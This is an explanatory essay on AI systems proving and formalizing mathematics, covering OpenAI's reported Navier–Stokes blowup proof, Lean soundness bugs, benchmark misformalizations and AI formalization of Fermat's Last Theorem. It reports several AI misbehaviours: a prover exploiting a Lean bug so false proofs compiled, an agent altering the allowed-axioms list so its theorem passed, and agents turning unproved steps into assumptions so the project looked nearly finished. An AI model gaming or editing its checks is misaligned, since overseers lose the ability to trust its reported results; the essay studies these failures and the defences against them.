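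OpenAI's proof also relies on large terms that cancel. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks. The terms for acceleration, pressure and friction all become huge, but they cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains. The energy can stay finite because the fast region keeps shrinking. If a swirl shrinks to half its size in every direction while its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed quadruples, so its energy halves. The full proof, in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, starts with the fluid at rest and works for any positive viscosity.

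In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, Lei and Ren (2026) explain the cancellation for other mathematicians and claim no original contribution. A first version of the vortex leaves behind a term that becomes infinite, so the proof adds rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow to remove it. A pulse's velocity averages to zero, but the momentum it carries depends on the square of the velocity, which has a nonzero average. (3 and −3 average to 0, but their squares average to 9.) With pulses of the right strength in the right places, this momentum cancels the infinite term, and further rounds of correction leave a smooth force.

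The idea of breaking the equations with a carefully built force comes from Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that most researchers were using computer simulations to look for blowup, while Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation developed methods that did not use computers. By 2023 the two had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. But their force was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

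Their method builds a flow in layers. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, summarizes it as repeatedly adding a correction that varies more rapidly in space than the earlier ones and emerges close to the time of blowup. The existing flow amplifies each correction until it becomes the dominant layer, and then the next one is added.

The difficulty is that infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Suppose layer n contributes a ripple of height 1/2ⁿ with 4ⁿ waves per unit of length. The heights add up to 1, but the slopes grow like 2ⁿ, so the total is too jagged to have a slope. If the heights shrink much faster than the waves multiply, the slopes have a finite sum, as do the slopes of the slopes and so on, so the total is smooth. In August 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University,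 achieved a smooth force for the Euler equations with extensive help from AI models.

### Who decided what

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumor that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they set agents to work on all the open ones. OpenAI later connected the rumor to Alpöge and Buckmaster, whose result was for the Euler equations rather than a Millennium problem.

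Olympiad contestants know that every problem they are given has a solution. OpenAI's researchers had a similar hint about Navier–Stokes, and although it was mistaken, it was enough to start their search. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) asks whether word of an unpublished proof can now lead people to spend millions of dollars trying to find a proof first.

From OpenAI's account, the decisions divide up as follows:

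| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Try every open Millennium problem and a few others | People |
| Give A and B to some groups of agents, and C and D to others | People |
| Add easier problems, including blowup for the Euler equations | People |
| Choose the ideas and calculations to try within a group | Agents |
| Move agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and show them the Euler proof | People |
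| Switch to a further trained version of the model during the run | People |
| Encourage different groups to try different approaches | People |
| Pool insights between groups | People, who had OpenAI's coding agent Codex pick out the most useful ones |
| Settle on a particular flow and force | Agents |
| Have GPT-6 Astra write and check a Lean version | People |

Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on one of the easier problems, the Euler equations, and proved that blowup can happen there with no outside force. This surprised OpenAI's researchers and persuaded them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. Agents proved C on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. If the Euler agents were among the first to start, the concentrated effort that followed their result lasted less than 40 hours. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents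 working at once. The Lean version took another 17 hours.

That group had also received pooled insights from the others. The agents did the mathematics, but people repeatedly decided where more of it was worth doing based on what the agents had found so far, as in ordinary research management but unusually quickly.

There is also a dispute over credit for the choice of target and method. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year on forced blowup, using OpenAI's Codex as well as Claude. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to forcing after hearing of their progress, and he asked whether its models had learned from the pair's private sessions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, that the proofs differ significantly, and that it gave agents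 all four statements. That original assignment does not settle who is right, because a team could start on all four statements and later favor the forced ones. OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations. On 8 September it also said that de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method from theirs, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

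### What the run cost

Across all the problems, the agents sent each other 4.9 million messages and wrote about 300 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. Navier–Stokes accounted for 2.7 million of the messages and about 130 billion of the tokens. More than half of the tokens went into other problems, and the Euler proof is the only result on those problems that OpenAI announced with the Navier–Stokes proof.

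Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that company executives also put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Willison gives a higher figure of $15 million for all the problems OpenAI tried, based on 300 billion output tokens at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, close to the company's estimate.

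The public price is only a rough guide, since the agents ran on a different model and the sum leaves out everything they read. All of these estimates are larger than the prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

### What stayed fixed and what grew

The target was the firmest of the five bounds. People outside OpenAI had written the four statements long before, and people at OpenAI chose which ones each group would attempt. But proving C still meant finding, among infinitely many candidates, an initial state and a force that lead to breakdown, and the agents had to invent the force.

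OpenAI added agents during the search and then gave them a better model. As in the Riemann hypothesis thought experiment, a finite goal took up more and more resources, but here people added them, because more computing had begun to look more likely to succeed. OpenAI has not published any limit on time or money that it set in advance, and the success after 88 hours does not show when it would have given up.

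The agents were limited to running code, sending messages within their own group and reading a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated them as strictly as in its other tests of frontier models. In its account of the run, the company does not mention any breach like those that led it to pause a different model in July.

Success was checkable, but the machine check came at the end. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents reached their proof 17 hours before the Lean version was complete. *NavierStokesAndEuler*, which describes the company's Lean files, lists two Navier–Stokes theorems corresponding to C and D. People then treated the project as finished.

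Whether the search was finished depends on the goal. The prize requires a proof of only one statement, so anyone who wanted to solve the official problem could stop. The groups working on A and B had not met their goal, because a proof of C leaves A open. OpenAI has not said when it stopped them. Although a program could check a proof of C, people had to decide that proving C was enough.

### The written proof and the Lean proof

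OpenAI released a 166-page paper along with the Lean files, but the kernel checked only the files. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they do not match step by step. In one lemma, the paper controls the derivatives of a function using four more derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The paper's claim is stronger, so the Lean check does not establish it. Elsewhere, a bound involving the pressure differs in both its formula and its argument.

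A small experiment by Bastounis and colleagues shows how such gaps arise. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. The chatbot used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a valid proof of the theorem without checking the original argument.

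Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not say that OpenAI's paper contains an error. The mismatch is harmless for someone who only wants to know whether C holds. It matters more to mathematicians who want to learn the method, since they will read the paper and cannot rely on Lean to have caught any mistakes in it.

### Blowup without a force

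Scientific American reports that most experts write the Navier–Stokes problem without the force because they assume any blowup would be the same with or without it. To them, the proof solved the official problem but might not have solved the one they had in mind, and some could see it as exploiting a loophole. Fefferman, who wrote the official wording that allows the force, was thrilled.

The force matters because it, rather than the fluid itself, might be responsible for the blowup. Fefferman made a similar point about some earlier blowup results, in which the fluid was inside a container. He told Quanta Magazine that the wall might then be responsible, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". In OpenAI's example the fluid starts at rest, so without the force it would never move.

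The force in OpenAI's proof also had to keep acting until the blowup. If it stopped shortly before, mathematicians could treat the flow at that moment as a new start, and they would have blowup without a force, which the proof did not establish for a real fluid. In the toy equation, the push can stop early, because y becomes infinite by itself once it is above 1.

Other researchers soon narrowed the gap. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) shows that, for any limit above zero, there is a moving fluid that blows up under a smooth force that never exceeds the limit. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, started from OpenAI's example and found that, by some ways of measuring the difference between two forces, every smooth force on a fluid at rest has another one arbitrarily close to it that causes blowup.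 This fails for measures that give more weight to rapid variation in space. Statement A, however, is about a force of exactly zero.

Mathematicians also wanted to understand why fluids behave as they do, which is not part of any formal statement. Tao calls solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for developing understanding. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) had pointed out that an answer in either direction would not radically change how people model the weather, and worried that an AI solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians felt they weren't learning much from the solution. The "so far" in the title was fair, since the simplified proof and Lei and Ren's account both appeared by November.

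The unforced case stayed open for another ten weeks. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, along with a Lean version. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a proof for the unforced Euler equations, a case OpenAI's agents had settled in September. AI models did much of the work on both proofs. Blowup without a force disproves statement A and proves C a second time, with f equal to zero.

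Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the Navier–Stokes strategy as among those experts had expected to work. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales. If the pattern returns at half the size and twice the speed, each repetition takes a quarter as long as the last. Infinitely many repetitions then fit into a finite time, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … adds up to 4/3.

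The computer's flow only nearly satisfies the equations, so the proof also has to show that an exact solution exists close by. A similar argument for the square root of 2 can be checked by hand. The square of 1.414 is slightly less than 2 and the square of 1.415 is slightly more, so the exact root must lie between them, even though nobody has written out all its digits. For a fluid, this step needs careful estimates of how errors grow.

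Tao judged the Euler proof the better digested of the two. The Navier–Stokes paper was "technically human-readable" and its general strategy was clear, but someone still had to write the proof up properly.

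## False proofs that passed a checker

When a proof is too long or too rough for people to follow, as the first proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of blowup without a force were, people trust it mostly because a program checked it. But proof checkers have bugs. Mathematicians who write proofs by hand seldom run into them, because an honest mistake is unlikely to be one that the checker wrongly accepts. An AI system that tries enormous numbers of proofs and keeps whatever passes is far more likely to find a bug.

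Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one false proof in a million. A mathematician who submits ten false proofs over a career has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting one through. A system that makes ten million false attempts during training would get about ten through on average. Each would receive the same score as a real proof, so the system would learn to produce more like them.

### Proofs that never reached the kernel

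In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning, produced false proofs that compiled in Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three of the model's claimed proofs, two of them for PutnamBench problems, proved nothing. A bug in an older version of Lean had let the files compile without a warning even though the kernel had never checked the theorems. A reader named Wang Jingting noticed the false proofs, according to a list of past failures in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users. The command `#print axioms` would also have exposed them.

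Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that raises their score. Three proofs are little evidence for such a broad claim. Still, there is no sign that anyone asked the model to use the bug, and a model scored only on whether its file compiles would be rewarded for using it.

Partly because of this case, Rute called on Lean's developers to provide a standard checker, and they later released one called *comparator*. Like SafeVerify, it compares the proved statement with a trusted challenge file and rejects forbidden axioms. It also processes the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports it in a format that can't run code, and the kernel checks the exported proof. In December 2025, Rute thought comparator was a beta version at best, but also that attempts to trick Lean had been rare.

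### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture, now nearly a century old, is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel by Chris Bailey, accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the failure in a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

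On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False, the statement that is never true. Every statement follows from False, so the same method could just as easily have "proved" the conjecture. A bug that lets a checker accept a proof of False is a *soundness bug*. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan reported this one.

The fault was in the kernel's code, not in the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel skipped a check when it handled certain data types, so part of a definition went unexamined. An earlier stage of Lean normally catches the error, but the disproof bypassed that stage. A release note from Lean (2026) warns that the bug could be exploited even against people who used Comparator.

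Nanoda made the check that the official kernel left out, but it had an unrelated gap, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which its current version no longer had. The disproof passed both programs because the old nanoda wrongly accepted the part that the official kernel never inspected. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works if people keep both kernels up to date.

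By one account, Kumar had found the kernel bug and knowingly used it to help launch a company that uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker that Kumar co-wrote. If so, the case shows a weakness in the checker rather than an AI system cheating unprompted. It is less clear how the disproof also came to match the gap in nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the bugs were found so close together because strong models had become able to find them.

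### How much a second kernel adds

The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. A week earlier, Lean (2026) had published a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting that bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator. According to the August release notes from Lean (2026), five of the twelve kernel changes fixed soundness problems, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug, and two of the five problems affected users of comparator.

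A false proof can pass even when the kernel has no flaw. The security company Trail of Bits was testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer when it found a flaw in a Lean function that extracts pieces of text. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a few nonsensical lines as a correct proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since patched the function. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which discusses the Collatz case, points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have also had soundness bugs.

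One defense is to have several kernels check the same proof. Slides from Lean (2026) describe an online arena where anyone can submit a kernel, so that a disagreement between two of them reveals a bug in at least one. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records a proof of False that several versions of the official kernel accepted because they derived a faulty rule for a data type. They derived the same faulty rule when they rechecked the exported proof, but kernels that construct the rule in their own way rejected the proof.

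Differences in how kernels are written matter more than the number of kernels. The kernel lean4lean had the Collatz bug too, because its approach to those data types was copied from the official kernel. If two kernels each wrongly accept one false proof in a million, for unrelated reasons, only one in a trillion will get past both, but if they share the faulty code, the rate is still one in a million.

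Even the figure of one in a trillion assumes that false proofs occur at random. A system that can study both kernels can look for a proof that exploits a gap in each. The source code of Lean's kernels is public. In the proposal for an AI that only outputs proofs, the AI was not supposed to know the verifier's exact code.

A stronger defense is to prove the kernel correct, as people had done for two of the checkers used on the Riemann hypothesis. This removes most of the risk from a Collatz-style bug, but only if the proof reaches the kernel and nobody has tampered with the surrounding checks.

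### An agent that edited its own check

Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which an AI agent tampered with a check, in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗=RE*. MIP∗ = RE is a theorem about what a referee can verify by questioning two untrusted provers who share quantum entanglement. The team had agents write a Lean proof of one of the theorem's main ingredients, and the agents produced 126,367 lines of code over 63 days.

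One of the project's automatic checks compared the axioms behind each theorem with a list of allowed ones. When a theorem failed this check, an agent altered the list so that the theorem would pass. An audit found the change fourteen minutes later. Nobody had asked the agent to do this, so the incident is better evidence of AI systems cheating than the Collatz case.

It was the only such event the project recorded across 1,904 closed issues and proposed changes, so the rate was low, at least among events that people or other agents noticed. The quick discovery is reassuring, but it depended on a separate audit that the agent had not also changed.

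Success is checkable only if the checking procedure is fixed, and the agent could edit this one. Some limits on what the system can do are therefore necessary, even if the mathematics is purely abstract. The team protected its review instructions with such a limit. When an agent proposed a change to them, reviewers still used the old version to review it.

A much more common problem was what Lu and colleagues call *statement drift*, in which agents change a statement until it no longer expresses the intended claim. The main theorem was meant to show that certain measurements exist, but an early version included this conclusion among its hypotheses, so anyone using the theorem had to supply the measurements first. Lean correctly accepted the proof, because every statement implies itself.

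Such changes made the project look nearly finished. On 29 April 2026, only one explicit `sorry` placeholder remained, but 114 of the 283 target statements and definitions were incomplete. Agents had removed placeholders by turning unproved steps into assumptions. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose to ten. The team also added a program that flags any hypothesis resembling the theorem's conclusion, and human maintainers and AI reviewers kept looking for less obvious cases.

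### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Many formal statements are wrong before anyone runs a prover on them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five widely used benchmarks, collections of problems for testing provers. One of these, CombiBench, had a problem about an endless repeating word, such as …abbabbabb…. The word's *minimal period* is the shortest shift that leaves it unchanged, which is 3 here.

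The problem supposes that the minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ. It asks for a proof that at least n finite words are "ubiquitous", meaning that each occurs in the endless word with an a before it, with a b before it, with an a after it and with a b after it. To express that N is minimal, an early Lean version required that no natural number smaller than N be a period. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and shifting a word by 0 leaves it unchanged. In the example, 1 and 2 are not periods, but 0 is.

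The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, so no word satisfies them. Such a statement is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true only because it applies to nothing. It would still be provable if its conclusion were 1 = 2. A model proved it by pointing out the contradiction, without any argument about ubiquitous words. Considering only periods greater than 0 fixes the problem, and CombiBench has since corrected the statement.

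A mistranslation can also make a problem impossible. One exercise asks on which day t, from 1 to 6, the quantity t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0. In that version, 4 − 24 is 0 and the total is 180, so the claim that day 2 is the answer is false.

To look for such faults on a large scale, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that scan Lean statements for suspicious patterns, such as subtraction that might stop at 0 or division by something that might be 0. The programs produced 4,833 findings, and for 398 of them a machine could prove that something was wrong, for instance by giving a counterexample or deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses. Half of the 398 were axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench, and a prover can cite an axiom instead of proving anything.

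The larger figure counts findings across 13 versions of the five benchmarks, so one mistake can appear several times, and many findings are only warnings. The team checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 to be real problems. The scan also misses many faults because it can't detect most errors of meaning, such as a missing condition.

These faults can raise or lower a prover's score. The team picked 20 statements with proven faults and gave them to two provers, which solved none. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, some statements were weaker than the originals and so easier to prove. Correcting them lowered the provers' scores.

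Outside the benchmarks, Harmonic's Aristotle proved a formal statement of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than the one Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the statement until this trivial proof appeared.

### Checking the statement

Comparator can't detect a misformalization in the challenge file, because it treats that file as correct. This is a smaller problem for famous conjectures, whose formal statements many people have examined. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow pointed out that an ordinary lemma in a new paper is harder to check. Even if the author is honest and cooperative, a typical referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version means the same as the English.

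In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) combine several automatic checks on the statements they are formalizing from a large reference work on mathematical functions, such as the gamma function. One AI model compares each Lean statement with the original. Another translates the Lean back into English without access to the code's comments, and a separate judge compares the translation with the source.

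Where possible, a program also puts numbers into both sides of an equation to check that they agree. This catches a wrong sign almost at once, but it can miss an isolated exception, such as n = −1 in the usual formula for the integral of xⁿ.

The last check is for vacuous statements. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with an unrelated one and tests whether the old proof still works. If it does, the hypotheses most likely contradict each other. This check would have exposed the proof about endless words. Mei and Douglas added it after a statement about the zeros of certain integrals passed the back-translation test. Its hypotheses looked reasonable in English, but nothing could satisfy all of them.

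They tested the combined method on statements that people had already labeled right or wrong, and compared it with a single model, GPT-5.5, acting as a judge:

| Collection | Method | Wrong statements accepted | Right statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | Combined checks | 5 of 289 | 82 of 182 |
| Mathematical functions | GPT-5.5 alone | 28 of 289 | 32 of 182 |
| Graduate mathematics | Combined checks | 3 of 106 | 94 of 245 |
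| Graduate mathematics | GPT-5.5 alone | 10 of 106 | 28 of 245 |
| Undergraduate mathematics | Combined checks | 14 of 204 | 24 of 163 |
| Undergraduate mathematics | GPT-5.5 alone | 26 of 204 | 13 of 163 |

The combined checks let through fewer wrong statements in every collection, but they also flagged many more correct ones. On the mathematical functions, they flagged almost half of the correct statements, leaving human reviewers a lot of work. Mei and Douglas chose strict checks because they would rather flag a correct statement than accept a wrong one. The wrong statements in their own collection came from past errors, misprints and deliberate alterations. A system that searched for wrong statements that pass the checks might get more of them through.

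People therefore have to find some errors themselves. For the MIP∗ = RE project, an author of the original paper read the main statement and traced its definitions down to Lean's basic notions. This is probably the best available check, but it requires an expert with time and patience.

### A bet on the next false proof

Two specialists have bet $256 on whether a false proof will get past both the software and the experts. Max, who has about eight years' experience with formal methods, bet that this would happen within a year. Thomas, who reviews programs that extend Lean for the Mathlib Initiative, bet against it. For Max to win, an AI-generated Lean proof must pass the checking software, comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it. It must then take at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof exploits a bug or proves a subtly wrong statement.

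Both expect that people will find more soundness bugs and that some AI systems will cheat. Max thinks companies have a strong financial incentive to train models on formal proofs, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that exploit flaws in their tests. Max's experience in computer security also suggests that nobody can foresee every trick. Some attacks have exploited the physics of memory chips, which nobody could discover by reading the code.

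Thomas expects that Lean's users would find the flaw in time. They can export the suspect proof in a form that can't harm their computers, load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine every part of it. A trick that gets past the kernel may fail another kind of check. For example, if someone writes out the faulty Collatz definition as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Thomas also thinks the commands needed for such tricks are distinctive and often easy to find with a text search.

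They disagree mainly about how quickly experts can find a well-hidden flaw, and the Collatz case doesn't settle this. Three days passed before Gopinathan's report, but anyone who reviewed the disproof could tell it was a cheat, according to the same account that says Kumar knew about the bug. A flaw would be harder to find in a proof the size of the one for the Riemann hypothesis. Thomas is seriously worried about small exploits inside very large proofs.

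Max and Thomas both want developers to treat soundness bugs as security flaws, with official records and enough money to fix them. NIST's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, now covers the Collatz bug. Verified kernels make it harder for Max to win the bet through a kernel bug, but they don't prevent wrong statements, which Thomas admits to having paid less attention to. A false proof also can't count toward the bet if nobody finds its flaw.

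## Formalizing known theorems and verifying software

Proving the wrong statement is less likely when the theorem is famous and already has a proof. Mathematicians know roughly how the proof goes, and the remaining work is to write it out in enough detail for a kernel to check. Software companies want something similar when they ask for a proof that a program they already use won't crash.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

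Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a gap in it, and the corrected proof appeared in 1995. Since 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize the theorem in Lean, with funding until 2029. In August 2026 Claude finished a separate formalization in 11 days.

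According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only line of Lean that people wrote was the statement of the theorem. During the run they sent occasional encouragement and instructions, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The agents had Mathlib and a published exposition of Wiles's argument to work from, and they adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier formalization of a special case.

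The agents also needed a way to organize the work. Anthropic reports that Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. They succeeded using Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that stores a proof as a graph of statements, each linked to the statements its proof relies on.

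For Fermat's Last Theorem, the top of such a graph looks roughly like this. Any n above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime p. If n = pk, a solution for n also gives one for p, because aⁿ = (aᵏ)ᵖ. It is therefore enough to rule out 4 and the odd primes, and mathematicians settled 4 and 3 long ago. For larger primes, the argument continues:

1. A solution would give an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called the Frey curve.
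2. By a theorem of Barry Mazur, a certain system of symmetries attached to this curve can't be split into simpler ones.
3. By the work of Wiles and Richard Taylor, the curve corresponds to a *modular form*, a highly symmetric function.
4. By a theorem of Kenneth Ribet, there would then also have to be a modular form of one very simple kind.
5. No modular form of that kind exists, so neither does the solution.

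Each step depends on others, and the agents kept dividing the steps until Lean accepted a proof of every piece. The final graph contains 29,511 theorems, whose proofs contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas. The full formalization is about 13 million lines long.

The agents wrote these intermediate statements themselves, and some were false. Other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, but they made mistakes too. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The reviewer had assumed that if r times F equals r times G, then F equals G. This rule holds for ordinary numbers but not for the geometric objects in the proof. It also fails on a 12-hour clock, where twice 1 and twice 7 both come to 2. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found the error and decided to post a correction.

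Even with a known proof to follow, the agents could not tell how much work remained. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. Another step that one agent had estimated would take "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes. A time cap based on these estimates would have been far too high. Anthropic's accounts mention no cap set in advance. The run produced about six billion output tokens, which would cost very roughly $300,000 at the GPT-6 Astra price that Willison used for the Navier–Stokes search.

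When the prove2me platform marked the theorem as proved, someone on the team asked whether it was now formalized. An agent replied that it should be described as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The platform checks each proof against only the statements it cites, so two theorems that relied on each other could in principle both pass. The team therefore recompiled everything outside the platform and built it as a single Lean project, which would have failed if the theorem depended on any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. Comparator confirmed the statement, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof.

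### Choosing the lemmas and definitions

The agents had infinitely many true statements about elliptic curves to choose from, but a lemma was worth proving only if it helped prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform, and about 97% of them ended up in the final proof.

A target doesn't always keep agents on course this well. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, describe agents that drift towards correct but irrelevant lemmas, or get stuck in a growing number of subproblems and lose track of the theorem. Their system keeps only the target statements fixed. One agent drafts a plan of lemmas, trying to arrange them so that if one is wrong, few others have to change. A reviewer, which can't edit anything, checks the target statements against the intended theorems before proving starts. Other agents then work upwards from lemmas whose requirements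 are already proved, splitting or correcting lemmas as they go. The system formalized seven theorems about Erdős problems, using 258 lemmas and theorems in all.

Working towards a single theorem also produces mathematics that is hard to reuse. Claude proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and Wiles only in the restricted forms that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. In its own assessment of the proof, it found that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Buzzard's team is instead writing general definitions and theorems that other mathematicians can build on, and moving them into Mathlib. That work, unlike Claude's, is open-ended, because a kernel can confirm that a definition was good enough for one proof, but there is no test for whether it will suit proofs nobody has thought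 of yet.

Definitions cause more trouble when the theorem's statement depends on them. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem involves only positive whole numbers, addition, powers and equality, so a reader can check it quickly. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes a project whose theorem has a statement that is harder to check. The number 196,884 is a coefficient of the *j-function*, which mathematicians use to classify elliptic curves. It is one more than 196,883, the smallest number of dimensions in which the *Monster*, an enormous finite group of symmetries, can act nontrivially. The theorem explains this coincidence through an algebraic object whose symmetries form the Monster and whose dimensions, level by level, are coefficients of the j-function.

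The Lean statement is three lines long, but it uses definitions from two repositories that are too large to inspect quickly. One is Axiom's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. The repositories described one of the key objects in different coordinates, so Guu had to prove that the two descriptions agreed. They also required different versions of Lean and Mathlib, so Guu had to update one repository before connecting them.

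Guu argues that such libraries will always need trusted experts to check that the definitions still mean what people think they mean, especially after an update. The Fermat proof suggests how much upkeep a large formalization can need even when no meanings change. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching Mathlib, changed 26% of its proof files. The project met its original goal on 17 August, but anyone who wants to keep using the proof has to maintain it.

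### Proofs about programs

To verify software, people or AI systems prove a formal statement about what a program does. Tests can try only some of the possible inputs, but a proof can cover all of them.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude's proofs concern the small test programs that pass these inputs to the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the details, from which the property for each of the 239 entry points can be stated like this:

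*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, when it runs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.*

The number of inputs of this size has over 150 million digits, so no test could try them all. Some of the libraries did not have the property at first, and Claude had to fix bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

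The property is also narrower than "this library is secure", since it doesn't cover an input of 65 MB or parts of the library that the test program never calls. Most laptops and servers don't have RISC-V processors. A week later, Leip (2026) announced in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a whole Linux program of a common type on x86, a far more widely used family of processors.

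The effort this work takes is usually measured against seL4, a small operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 435 lines of C per person-year. For the 123 libraries, Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports 180 million lines of proof, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion. The comparison is skewed in Claude's favor, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than proving that it doesn't crash. Still, few projects could ever put 20 person-years into verifying 8,700 lines.

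### Who pays for proofs

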